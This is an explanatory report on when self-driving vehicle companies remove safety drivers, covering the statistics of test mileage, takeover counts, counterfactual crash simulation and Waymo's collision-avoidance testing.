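# When to remove the safety driver and begin driverless operation

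## What a safety driver does and what changes when the seat is empty

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and computers to do the work of a driver. Companies test these vehicles on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the automated system and can take over at once. Each company eventually removes the safety driver and begins driverless operation. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, did so in Arizona in November 2017. By December 2026 it had 4,000 vehicles in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. Most of the companies that followed, in the United States and China, also want to run robotaxis, or driverless taxis.

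No agreed test determines when a company can remove the safety driver. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) reviewed the methods proposed by standards bodies, regulators and researchers and found none that settles how safe is safe enough. Waymo instead uses a combination of its own methods, together with the judgment of its engineers and executives.

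### The basic terms

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis. "Driving" here covers steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and reacting to them, but not choosing the destination. Adaptive cruise control is not an automated driving system, because the person at the wheel still has to watch the road. SAE now calls such features "driver support systems", as the trade magazine Assembly reported. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) does not count a device that only warns of hazards as driving automation at all.

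A safety driver is like the adult who sits beside a learner driver. The essay *Safety Drivers for Robocars* makes the same comparison. It states plainly that road testing puts the public at risk, then discusses how much risk people should tolerate. The comparison fails in one respect, because a learner makes mistakes often enough to keep the adult alert, while a well-developed automated system may go for weeks without making one.

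The operational design domain is the roads, speeds, hours, weather and areas for which engineers designed the system. Motional, a robotaxi company that Hyundai controls, began driverless rides in Las Vegas in December 2026 on the Strip, downtown and in shopping districts, but not at the airport or on highways, according to CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*. The service ran from noon to 10 p.m., according to *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* (Dnistran). Evidence about a system holds only for the domain in which the company collected it. Webb and colleagues note that a street with a 25 mph limit may need a different analysis from a mix of faster roads, even for the same vehicle.

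When the vehicle cannot continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state and usually a stop. A human driver does this by pulling into a lay-by when a warning light comes on. Robotaxis are SAE Level 4 systems, so they must reach this state without relying on anyone to respond to a request for help. In Waymo's design, the backup computers brake the vehicle to a halt after a total failure, but after a lesser fault the system keeps driving until it can park, for example on a side street.

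In remote assistance, staff at a distance respond to the system's requests for help or suggest a path while the system keeps driving. SAE treats remote driving, in which a distant person controls the vehicle, as a separate function. Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, told Reuters that her remote staff never drive the vehicles but may tell them to avoid a road. Webb and colleagues say the same of Waymo's remote staff and add that its system does not depend on them for anything urgent or critical to safety. If that is right, remote assistance gets a stuck vehicle moving again but does not replace a safety driver who can brake immediately.

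### From mapping to paid rides

Companies usually move to driverless service in stages. Claims Journal (2025) described Waymo's stages as mapping and data collection, supervised tests, restricted public access, and finally fully driverless rides. The table below divides the process into smaller steps and uses a strict definition of driverless operation, in which no human, in the vehicle or remote, has any role in the driving.

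| Stage | Who is in the vehicle | Driverless? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mapping | A person who drives | No |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver | No |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | Yes |
| Employee rides | Staff as passengers | Only if none of them has to step in |
| Free public rides | Members of the public | Only if no employee aboard has to step in |
| Paid rides | Customers | Only if no employee aboard has to step in |

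The conditions in the last column matter because a company can carry paying customers long before it removes the driver. Motional's vehicles carried Uber customers in Las Vegas from March 2026 with a human behind the wheel, and driverless rides began nine months later. Tesla's robotaxi service, which opened to the public in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, was not driverless under the strict definition. The driver's seat was empty, but an employee sat in the front passenger seat to intervene when needed.

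Nuro, a Californian developer that supplies the driving system for Uber's planned robotaxis, has kept closer to the standard order. According to Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, supervised tests began in December 2025, California granted the driverless testing permit in May 2026, and driverless tests followed later that year. Employee rides were to come next, followed by public rides in early 2027. Waymo also starts with employees. *From the road* (July 2026) announced driverless operation for them in four more cities, while Waymo's newest vehicle model still drove with a specialist aboard. One company can therefore be at several stages at once, depending on the city and the vehicle.

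California law now requires part of this sequence. Under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

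Company figures for "self-driving" miles can include miles driven with a safety driver on board. Waymo counts every mile that the system drives, with or without a safety driver. By September 2020 it had recorded more than 20 million self-driving miles, of which 74,000, or fewer than four in every thousand, were driverless.

### Errors and missed catches

With a safety driver aboard, a crash that the system causes needs two failures. The system has to make a dangerous error, and the driver has to miss it or respond badly. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, build their account of test safety on these two rates. Some errors that the driver misses still end without harm, because the vehicle stops itself in time or because another motorist swerves. A simple model therefore has three terms:

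crashes per mile with a safety driver = *e* × *m* × *r*

Here *e* is the number of dangerous errors per mile, *m* is the share of them that the safety driver fails to catch, and *r* is the share of uncaught errors that neither the vehicle's own fallback nor other road users absorb. Removing the driver sets *m* to 1:

crashes per mile without a safety driver = *e* × *r*

Suppose a system makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. Its safety drivers miss 2% of these errors, and one in ten uncaught errors causes a crash. With the drivers aboard, the fleet has one such crash every 5 million miles. If the company removes the drivers and changes nothing else, it has one every 100,000 miles, fifty times as often. To get back to the old crash rate, the engineers would have to cut dangerous errors to one every 500,000 miles.

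The same arithmetic makes a good supervised record hard to interpret. Suppose another company has one crash per million miles with safety drivers aboard. Its driverless rate would be one crash per 100,000 miles if the drivers miss 10% of the system's errors, and one per 20,000 miles if they miss only 2%. The more vigilant the drivers, the fewer of the system's errors appear in the crash statistics, so a company has to estimate how often its drivers intervened successfully and what would have happened if they hadn't.

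Nobody knows *m* precisely, and it changes. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision gets harder as the automation improves, because people lose attention when nothing happens. They expect a driver to stay fairly alert while the system fails every few minutes. The dangerous period comes later, when failures are rare enough for the driver's mind to wander but still too frequent for the system to be safe alone. Once failures are rarer still, even a distracted driver does little harm to the overall result. Their curves are hypothetical, so they show how the danger could arise but not at what failure rate a particular fleet would face it.

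In the invented example, suppose new software reduces dangerous errors to one per 50,000 miles, but the drivers get bored and miss 15% of them instead of 2%. The software makes a fifth as many dangerous errors, yet the supervised fleet now crashes every 3.3 million miles instead of every 5 million. Without drivers, it would crash every 500,000 miles.

A company can use this result to argue that the person in the seat protects less and less as the system matures, so waiting longer to remove them achieves little. A sceptic can reply that 85% is still most of the protection, and that the company has probably not measured the figure anyway. Koopman and Osyk's reasoning, though, leads first to stricter training and monitoring of safety drivers in the middle of development, when a company might be tempted to relax.

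The model is crude because it leaves out crashes that safety drivers cause by grabbing the wheel unnecessarily. It also treats all errors as equally easy to catch, although a person has far less time to correct a sudden swerve at speed than a slow drift out of the lane. If the errors that remain in mature software are mostly sudden ones, an average over all past takeovers would overstate the safety driver's value.

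A driverless vehicle also needs a second way to steer and brake, because nobody can take over by hand when a system fails, as a person can in an ordinary car. Waymo therefore specified duplicate steering and braking actuators and a backup computer that can bring the vehicle to a stop. Safety drivers also deal with routine problems, such as driving round a delivery van when the system hesitates. Without them, the vehicle must resolve the situation, ask remote staff or stay where it is. So Webb and colleagues list completed trips, along with crash avoidance and obedience to traffic rules, among the things Waymo measures before removing the driver.

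The model gives a crash rate per mile, so the number of crashes also depends on how many miles the fleet drives. At one crash per 100,000 miles, ten vehicles that each cover 100 miles a day would have a crash about every hundred days, while a thousand would have one about every day. Waymo's policy is to start driverless operation small and expand gradually, which limits the harm if the estimate behind the decision was wrong.

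### The first dates, and the question they raise

| Company | Date | What began |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | November 2017 | Tests with an empty driver's seat, Phoenix area |
| Cruise | 2020 | Tests with an empty driver's seat, San Francisco |
| Cruise | 2021 | Driverless employee rides, San Francisco |
| Baidu | 2022 | Paid rides with no staff aboard, Wuhan and Chongqing |
| Tesla | December 2025 | Tests with no observer aboard, Austin |
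| Tesla | January 2026 | Public rides with no observer aboard, Austin |
| Nuro | November 2026 | Driverless robotaxi tests, San Francisco Bay Area |
| Motional | December 2026 | Driverless paid rides, Las Vegas |

The table leaves out single demonstration trips, such as the one Waymo gave a blind passenger two years before its 2017 tests. Two of the later rows need qualification. Motional had already tested without safety drivers for "a couple of years" by December 2022, according to TimesLIVE's *Uber, Motional launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2022). Nuro's row covers only its robotaxis, but the company built delivery robots first, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Uber to launch Bay Area robotaxi service next year* (2025). A company's first driverless date can also come well before the rest of its fleet goes driverless. Tesla's January rides used a few unsupervised cars among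 many with observers, as Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* reported. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running unsupervised until August, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

Companies describe these dates as the outcome of a safety review. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo delays any step for which it has not established readiness. By November 2025, in *Safe, Routine, Ready*, Waymo was calling driverless operation in a new city routine. It announced the step for five cities at once, though it was still weeks away in four of them. But Philip Koopman, the engineer who co-wrote the 2019 paper on road testing, told Congress in 2023 that companies have "significant incentives" to cut corners on safety.

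Whether a company meets or misses its target date does not, on its own, show whether its evidence was ready. When Motional's supervised service opened in March 2026, *Uber bets big on self-driving with Korea and Japan on board* (Visconti, 2026) reported that driverless operation would begin before the end of the year, and it began on 2 December. The evidence may have been ready by then, or the deadline may have led Motional to call it ready. Tesla planned to remove its observers by the end of 2025, but *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor* (Klender) describes it as "not quite ready" then, and the change came a few weeks later. Nuro's public launch moved from late 2026 to early 2027 because the company needed to refine the product and complete the final permits, its chief operating officer said, according to Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie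 al volante* (2026).

It would be more telling if a company had set a threshold before it saw its results, and had delayed a launch because the results fell short. The question is whether each of these companies used such evidence to choose when to remove the safety driver, or chose the date because of investors, rivals and promised launch dates and did the safety review afterward.

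## Why test miles alone cannot prove a driverless vehicle safe

The most direct way to measure how often a vehicle crashes is to drive it and count the crashes. This works reasonably well for minor crashes, which are common, but badly for deaths, which are rare. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a test fleet can drive a very long way without killing anyone and still be much more dangerous than human drivers.

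### What a clean record can show

Suppose a vehicle has the same small probability *p* of a fatal event in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The probability that it drives *n* miles without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−*np*). A tester who has seen no events can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is 5%. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *np* = 2.996, so:

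95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 / *n*

If the true rate were above this limit, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without an event.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the best-known figure in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock published by the policy research institute RAND. They calculated that 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough. If one person dies, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the fleet needs 435 million miles for 95% confidence.

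By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles, most of them with safety drivers. Even if all those miles had been driverless and nobody had died, the statistical upper limit on the death rate would have been 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the US rate. Average American drivers would cover the same distance without a death about four times in five, so one would expect such a record from almost any competent driver.

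*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 65,000 driverless miles around Phoenix between January 2019 and September 2020, with one collision, in which another car ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle that was slowing down. That is 15 collisions per million miles, but with a single event the 95% upper limit is 4.74 / 65,000, or about 73 per million, and the matching lower limit is about 0.8. American drivers have roughly 1.9 reported crashes per million miles. So by September 2020, almost three years after Waymo began driverless tests in the Phoenix area, these miles were still compatible with a crash rate less than half the human one or nearly forty times as high.

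### Estimating a rate, and beating the human one

The 275 million miles show only that the death rate is below a limit. Estimating the rate itself takes more driving, because the number of deaths varies by chance. With *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* times the estimate. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 deaths, which a fleet with the human death rate would have after 8.8 billion miles.

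Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. If *h* is the human death rate per mile and *a* is the vehicle's, the distance is:

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

Using 1.645 gives the test a 5% chance at most of declaring the vehicle safer when it is not, and using 0.842 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A vehicle that is 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion test miles. Over that distance, the fleet would kill about 99 people on average, compared with about 124 for human drivers. Because the difference between the rates is squared, a small improvement takes far more miles to show than a large one, and a vehicle only 5% safer would need 215 billion.

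| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These are best-case figures, because Kalra and Paddock treat the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it differs between countries. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give newer figures of one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. At those rates, the test without a death would take about 220 million miles in the United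 States and 575 million in the United Kingdom.

Waymo's 4,000 vehicles, at an assumed 100 miles a day each, would cover 275 million miles in under two years. But Waymo could build a driverless fleet of that size only because it had removed the safety drivers years earlier, so this evidence comes too late for the decision to remove them.

### What the total mileage hides

The formulas assume that the vehicle stays the same throughout the test, but test vehicles change. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driving systems, argues that the count has to start again after any change to the planning software, even to a single line, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new fault. If RAND's imaginary fleet of 100 vehicles drove nonstop and received new software every two months, each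 version would get about 3.7 million miles. Even if nobody died, the upper limit on that version's death rate would still be about 75 times the human rate.

Restarting the mile count after every update seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the vehicle's behaviour unchanged. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) describe a case in which the older miles might still count. If a simple safety system, separate from the machine-learned software, prevents most accidents, the overall accident rate might stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They offer this only as a first approximation, because new software makes different mistakes and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

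Updates also undermine the assumption that miles are independent of each other. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, and Koopman and Widen note that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A power cut that turns off traffic lights could do the same. Human drivers rarely all fail at the same time, so a good average over past miles is less reassuring for a fleet than for human drivers.

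The kind of road also matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a company can run up "low value" miles on empty roads that don't challenge the software. In Pennsylvania, according to Koopman and Widen, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the state's turnpike. A fleet that drove only on the turnpike and matched the state's average death rate would be doing worse than the human drivers around it. The national average also includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers. A new robotaxi that stays parked in bad weather should beat that average easily, so beating it would be little evidence that the software is good.

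Finally, most test miles are driven with a safety driver aboard, who prevents some crashes. In the previous section's example, safety drivers miss 2% of the system's dangerous errors, so the driverless crash rate is fifty times the supervised rate. At that ratio, 275 million supervised miles without a death would show only that the fleet's driverless death rate was less than fifty times the human rate. Showing that it was below the human rate would take almost 14 billion supervised miles without a death. The 2% is an invented figure, and drivers may catch a different share of fatal errors.

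### Adding what the engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation for RAND uses only the mileage and the number of events. Lorenzo Strigini, a co-author of the Zhao paper, wrote in a December 2025 mailing-list discussion that their conclusion is right if miles without an accident are the only evidence (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). But a company also has other evidence, such as the design of the backup systems and the results of simulations, and can include it by using Bayesian statistics. Before the road test, the tester uses this evidence to estimate how likely various death rates are, which is called the prior, and then updates the prior with the test results.

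The difficulty is that nobody can justify a complete prior, with a probability for every possible death rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask for much less. Engineers name a safety goal and say how confident they are that the vehicle already meets it. Many different priors fit those two statements, and the method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence at the end. If nobody has died, this worst case contains two possibilities. Either the vehicle only just meets the goal, with death rate *g*, or it is very slightly worse than human drivers, whose rate is *h*. After *n* miles without a death:

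odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as humans = prior odds × e^(*n*(*h* − *g*))

In the paper's main example, the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers. If engineers start out 90% confident that they have met this goal, their odds are 9 to 1. To reach 95% confidence, or 19 to 1, the road test has to roughly double those odds, and 69 million miles are enough to do that.

| Confidence before the road test that the vehicle is 100 times safer than humans | Miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as humans |
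|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. The figure for 50% is almost the same as RAND's 275 million miles. The reduction to 69 million therefore comes entirely from the prior. A company that was already 95% sure would not need the road test.

The method is only as good as the reasons for the 90%. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a longer version of the work, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing that figure on how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks later turned out to be free of safety faults. Such a history is imaginable for nuclear protection software, the field where earlier versions of the method originated, but in 2017 there were no driverless fleets to supply one. A company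 could verify that its backup computer stops the car after a fault, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a vehicle with perfectly working hardware and software can still crash because it makes bad decisions. A claim of 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement has to cover those decisions too.

A single death during the test would also raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula for tests with failures, under the same prior and their assumed limit on how safe any car can be. The requirement rises so much because the most cautious reading of "100 times safer or better" is then a vehicle so safe that a death would be almost impossible, which makes the death strong evidence that the vehicle is not that safe.

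The method is more useful for software updates. The 2020 paper extends it to two death rates, one before a change and one after, and lets engineers include what they know about how the two are related. If they have good grounds to think the new version is no worse than the old one, some of the old miles still count; otherwise, they have to start again almost from zero.

### Counting lesser crashes

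A fleet can measure injuries and minor crashes sooner than deaths because they happen much more often. In the table of RAND's figures, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet matches the human rate of reported injuries. A test programme could realistically drive that far, but it may not do so without an injury. Once injuries and crashes occur, showing a 20% improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. Companies reached tens of millions of driverless miles only well after the first launches.

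Crash rates for human drivers are uncertain too, because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock use a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but estimate the true rate at 382. A company that records every scrape and compares its crash rate with one based on police reports will look less safe than it is.

A bigger problem is that common crashes and fatal crashes are often of different kinds. Schwall and colleagues report that on American city roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, rear-end collisions make up 34% of crashes but only 5% of fatal ones. Vehicles striking pedestrians or cyclists account for 2% of crashes and 33% of fatal ones. If a driverless system halved rear-end collisions and doubled the number of pedestrians and cyclists hit, with everything else unchanged, total crashes would fall by 15% but fatal crashes would rise by about 30%.

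Koopman and Widen therefore doubt how well anyone can use less severe crashes to predict deaths, even with elaborate models such as Waymo's. Their doubt is reasonable, but it applies most strongly to a single total of all crashes. A company can count crashes by type and severity and look separately at those involving pedestrians, which would expose the imaginary system above. This requires even more miles, because each category has fewer crashes.

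### Rules in place of statistics

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that society will want driverless cars to be about 1,000 times safer than human drivers, and they estimate that demonstrating this would take at least 30 billion miles. RAND's stricter test would require about 275 billion miles to show the same improvement over the human death rate that RAND uses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the statistical approach hopeless at either mileage, and they propose to replace most of it with proof.

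The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. A car that follows the rules should never cause an accident and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Engineers can then try to prove that the planning software obeys the rules in every situation, however rare. The sensors may still miss something, and the paper that introduced the model proposes reducing this risk with independent sensing systems. If each of two systems misses one object in 10,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same object only once in 100 million. Each system can then meet a much looser standard, and the paper estimates that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough, which is 3 million miles at its assumed 30 mph.

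This deals with the software problem, since engineers can repeat a proof after each update without driving another billion miles. However, the multiplication works only if the two systems fail independently, and heavy rain can blind several kinds of sensor at once. The rules also depend on numbers left to discussions with regulators, such as how large a mistake by another driver counts as reasonable. A car that never causes an accident can still be in many. The one driverless collision in Waymo's 65,000 miles would probably not count against the vehicle under these rules, because another driver hit it from behind. A proof of this kind could justify more confidence before a road test, but somebody would still have to record what happens on the road.

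### The cost of waiting for proof

Another approach is to accept the uncertainty and estimate the harm of waiting. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared a policy that lets consumers buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to the extracts in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions examined, and over 30 years in all of them.

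RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and improve to about 90% safer by 2035. They account for 80% of American driving after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and sales don't begin until 2040. The cars reach 80% of driving within 30 years and save 580,000 lives by 2070. The twenty-year delay explains most of the difference of about half a million lives.

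Much of this result depends on the assumptions in the scenarios. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. The user supplies both. An early launch will usually save more lives if early sales speed up learning, but it may not if one bad crash turns the public against the technology. Kalra warned that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband co-founded Nuro and stated that he had no influence on the work. Koopman and Widen object on ethical grounds that a launch on these terms may put today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

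The 10% threshold is also almost impossible to check with test miles. By the formula in Kalra's 2016 study, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its death rate was 10% below that of human drivers. RAND's article acknowledges that there is no accepted method for telling when a car has reached a given threshold.

RAND's argument is about national policy and applies poorly to a single company's first launch. Ten robotaxis that each drive 100 miles a day cover 365,000 miles a year. Human drivers would cause about 0.004 deaths over that distance, so a fleet 10% safer would save one life every 2,500 years. By RAND's reasoning, a six-month delay leads to more deaths only if it pushes back the whole later expansion. The company can keep improving its software in the meantime with safety drivers aboard.

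A small fleet also limits the expected harm, which supports going ahead. If those ten cars were ten times as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause only about one death in 25 years. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies before widespread use partly because they doubt that any method can establish in advance whether the vehicles are safe. But even if ten cars drove for a year without a death, the upper limit on their death rate would be about 750 times the human rate, so a company that wants to expand from ten cars to a thousand needs another kind of evidence.

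## Supervised driving, simulated crashes and closed-course tests

While a safety driver is in the seat, nobody can observe how often the vehicle would crash without one. A company has to estimate this from driver takeovers, simulations and closed-track tests. Waymo has described its own version of all three, and it usually owns the simulator, the driving software and the standard the software has to meet.

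### Counting takeovers

A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving during a supervised test. California requires companies that test on its roads to report disengagements every year. These reports let companies and journalists rank developers long before most fleets had enough crashes to compare. In 2020 Waymo reported to the state 21 disengagements in 629,000 miles, or about one every 30,000 miles, according to Phoenix New Times' *Angry Residents, Abrupt Stops*. Waymo would not release the figure for Arizona, where it was already carrying passengers without safety drivers.

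The disengagement rate depends heavily on what a company counts. California's definition covers only certain safety-related disengagements, while Schwall and colleagues include every one. They studied 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019. In Waymo's simulations, 27 of the disengagements would have ended in a collision, fewer than one in a thousand. Waymo's drivers must therefore have disengaged more than 27,000 times, or at least once every 226 miles, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. That is over 100 times the California rate, although the roads and the year also differ.

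Even under a single definition, the disengagement rate can fall without any improvement in the software. In the first section's notation, safety drivers catch *e* × (1 − *m*) dangerous errors per mile, where *m* is the share they miss. The reported rate is this figure plus any unnecessary takeovers, so it also falls when drivers pay less attention. Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 50,000 miles. Drivers who miss 2% of the errors would make a necessary takeover about every 51,000 miles, and drivers who miss 15% would make one about every 59,000 miles, so the less attentive drivers would have the better rate. A company can also lower its rate by driving on easier roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they step in, which makes the test more dangerous.

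The disengagement count also gives little weight to takeovers that come too late. In January 2020, a Waymo minivan in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, moved forward at a green light and then stopped before the intersection. The safety driver saw a car coming up behind and pressed the accelerator to take control, but the system did not disengage in time, and the car, an unmarked police vehicle, hit the minivan. This crash would add at most one event to the count.

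### Replaying what the driver prevented

Counterfactual simulation is an attempt to recover the crashes that safety drivers prevented. Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo did this for each disengagement in its 2019 data:

1. Engineers load the vehicle's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with its recorded sensor data.
2. They let the driving software continue from that point and simulate where the vehicle would have gone. They use the version that was running at the time, because Waymo had used these same incidents to improve later versions.
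3. They compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users. If nothing overlaps, they count no contact.
4. If another path does overlap, they replace that person's recorded movements with a model of how a human would have braked or swerved, and check again.
5. If there is still a contact, they estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of the impact and from what the vehicle hit.

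The fourth step is necessary because other people react to what the vehicle does. Suppose a Waymo vehicle begins to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the safety driver takes over and keeps going, so the car behind never has to brake. In the replay, the Waymo vehicle slows down and the recorded car behind drives straight through it. A real driver would probably have braked, so the model adds the braking.

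In total, the study reports 47 contacts, including the one in Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| At least a 10% chance of injury, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but less severely, because the driver had taken over. The supervised fleet therefore had 19 real contacts in 6.1 million miles, and the simulations predict 46 without drivers, about 2.4 times as many. This ratio understates the drivers' contribution, because in 13 of the 19 real contacts another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo vehicle, which a safety driver can rarely prevent. Excluding collisions of this kind, the fleet had at most six contacts with drivers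 aboard, and the simulations predict 32 without them. By this estimate, the drivers prevented at least four out of five of the remaining contacts.

The predicted total is about 7.5 contacts per million miles. It includes events as minor as a pedestrian walking into a stationary vehicle, so it cannot be compared with rates based on police reports. Schwall and colleagues say that Waymo's rates compare favourably with those from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars, but they give no figures. The mileage is too small to measure the rate of severe collisions.

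In all eight of the most severe events, another driver broke a traffic rule or drove carelessly. Some of the less severe events raise more doubts about Waymo's own driving. In four of them, the safety driver took over, but in simulations without the takeover, the vehicle slowed for a right turn and then turned into a car that was trying to pass it on the right. The other driver was arguably at fault, but a company needs to know about this behavior before it removes the safety driver.

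### How much depends on the behaviour model

Schwall and colleagues' model gives one response for each situation, although real drivers' responses vary. A driver who reacts a second later at 45 mph travels another 66 feet before braking. Schwall and colleagues accept that some of their simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some collisions avoided in simulation might have happened if the other driver had been distracted. But Waymo applied the model only where paths already overlapped, so it could use the model to rule out a suspected collision but not to find one that the first comparison had missed.

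Engineers also have to decide when the model applies. In one case, a car was approaching the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped and the car hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. This was cautious, since an alert driver might have avoided the crash, but it shows that whether a serious crash appears in the results can depend on an assumption about one person.

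Research on other simulators suggests that realistic human reactions are hard to produce. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with those from several programs that generate crash scenarios. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, while the simulated drivers in two of the programs, LD-scene and Strive, mostly kept accelerating. The paper's own program, CrashSim, did better. The comparison did not include Waymo's simulator, where the more worrying error would be simulated people braking too reliably, because the simulator would then undercount collisions.

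Waymo also runs new software on recordings of old drives, which lets it simulate millions of driverless miles a day. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes this method as easier to scale but rates the takeover replays as more credible, because the software was driving until the driver stepped in. A replay of a whole drive contains more simulated driving, so more of the result depends on the models.

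### Tests against an attentive driver

Takeover replays cover only the dangerous situations the fleet has met. To test rarer ones, Waymo simulates thousands of emergencies that somebody else causes, for example by running a red light. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo used before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. Most of the simulations use sensor data Waymo recorded on a closed track, where staff acted out the conflicts at safe distances. Engineers then changed the speeds and positions to make a collision more likely.

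The human benchmark in these tests is a simulated driver who is sober and always looking at the danger. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real driver is always this attentive, so the standard is higher than average human driving. The model's response time follows a straight line:

response time = *a* + *b* × (time the surprising event takes to unfold)

Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering *a*, which gives the simulated driver faster reactions. It uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, but does not publish either value. Waymo also simulates the driver braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and scores only the best of the three outcomes, whereas a real driver has to choose one maneuver.

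The San Francisco and Phoenix tests contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, such as vehicles cutting across the road. To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as the simulated driver in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. Kusano and colleagues report that the system passed, but they don't say by how much. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the result is not a predicted crash rate.

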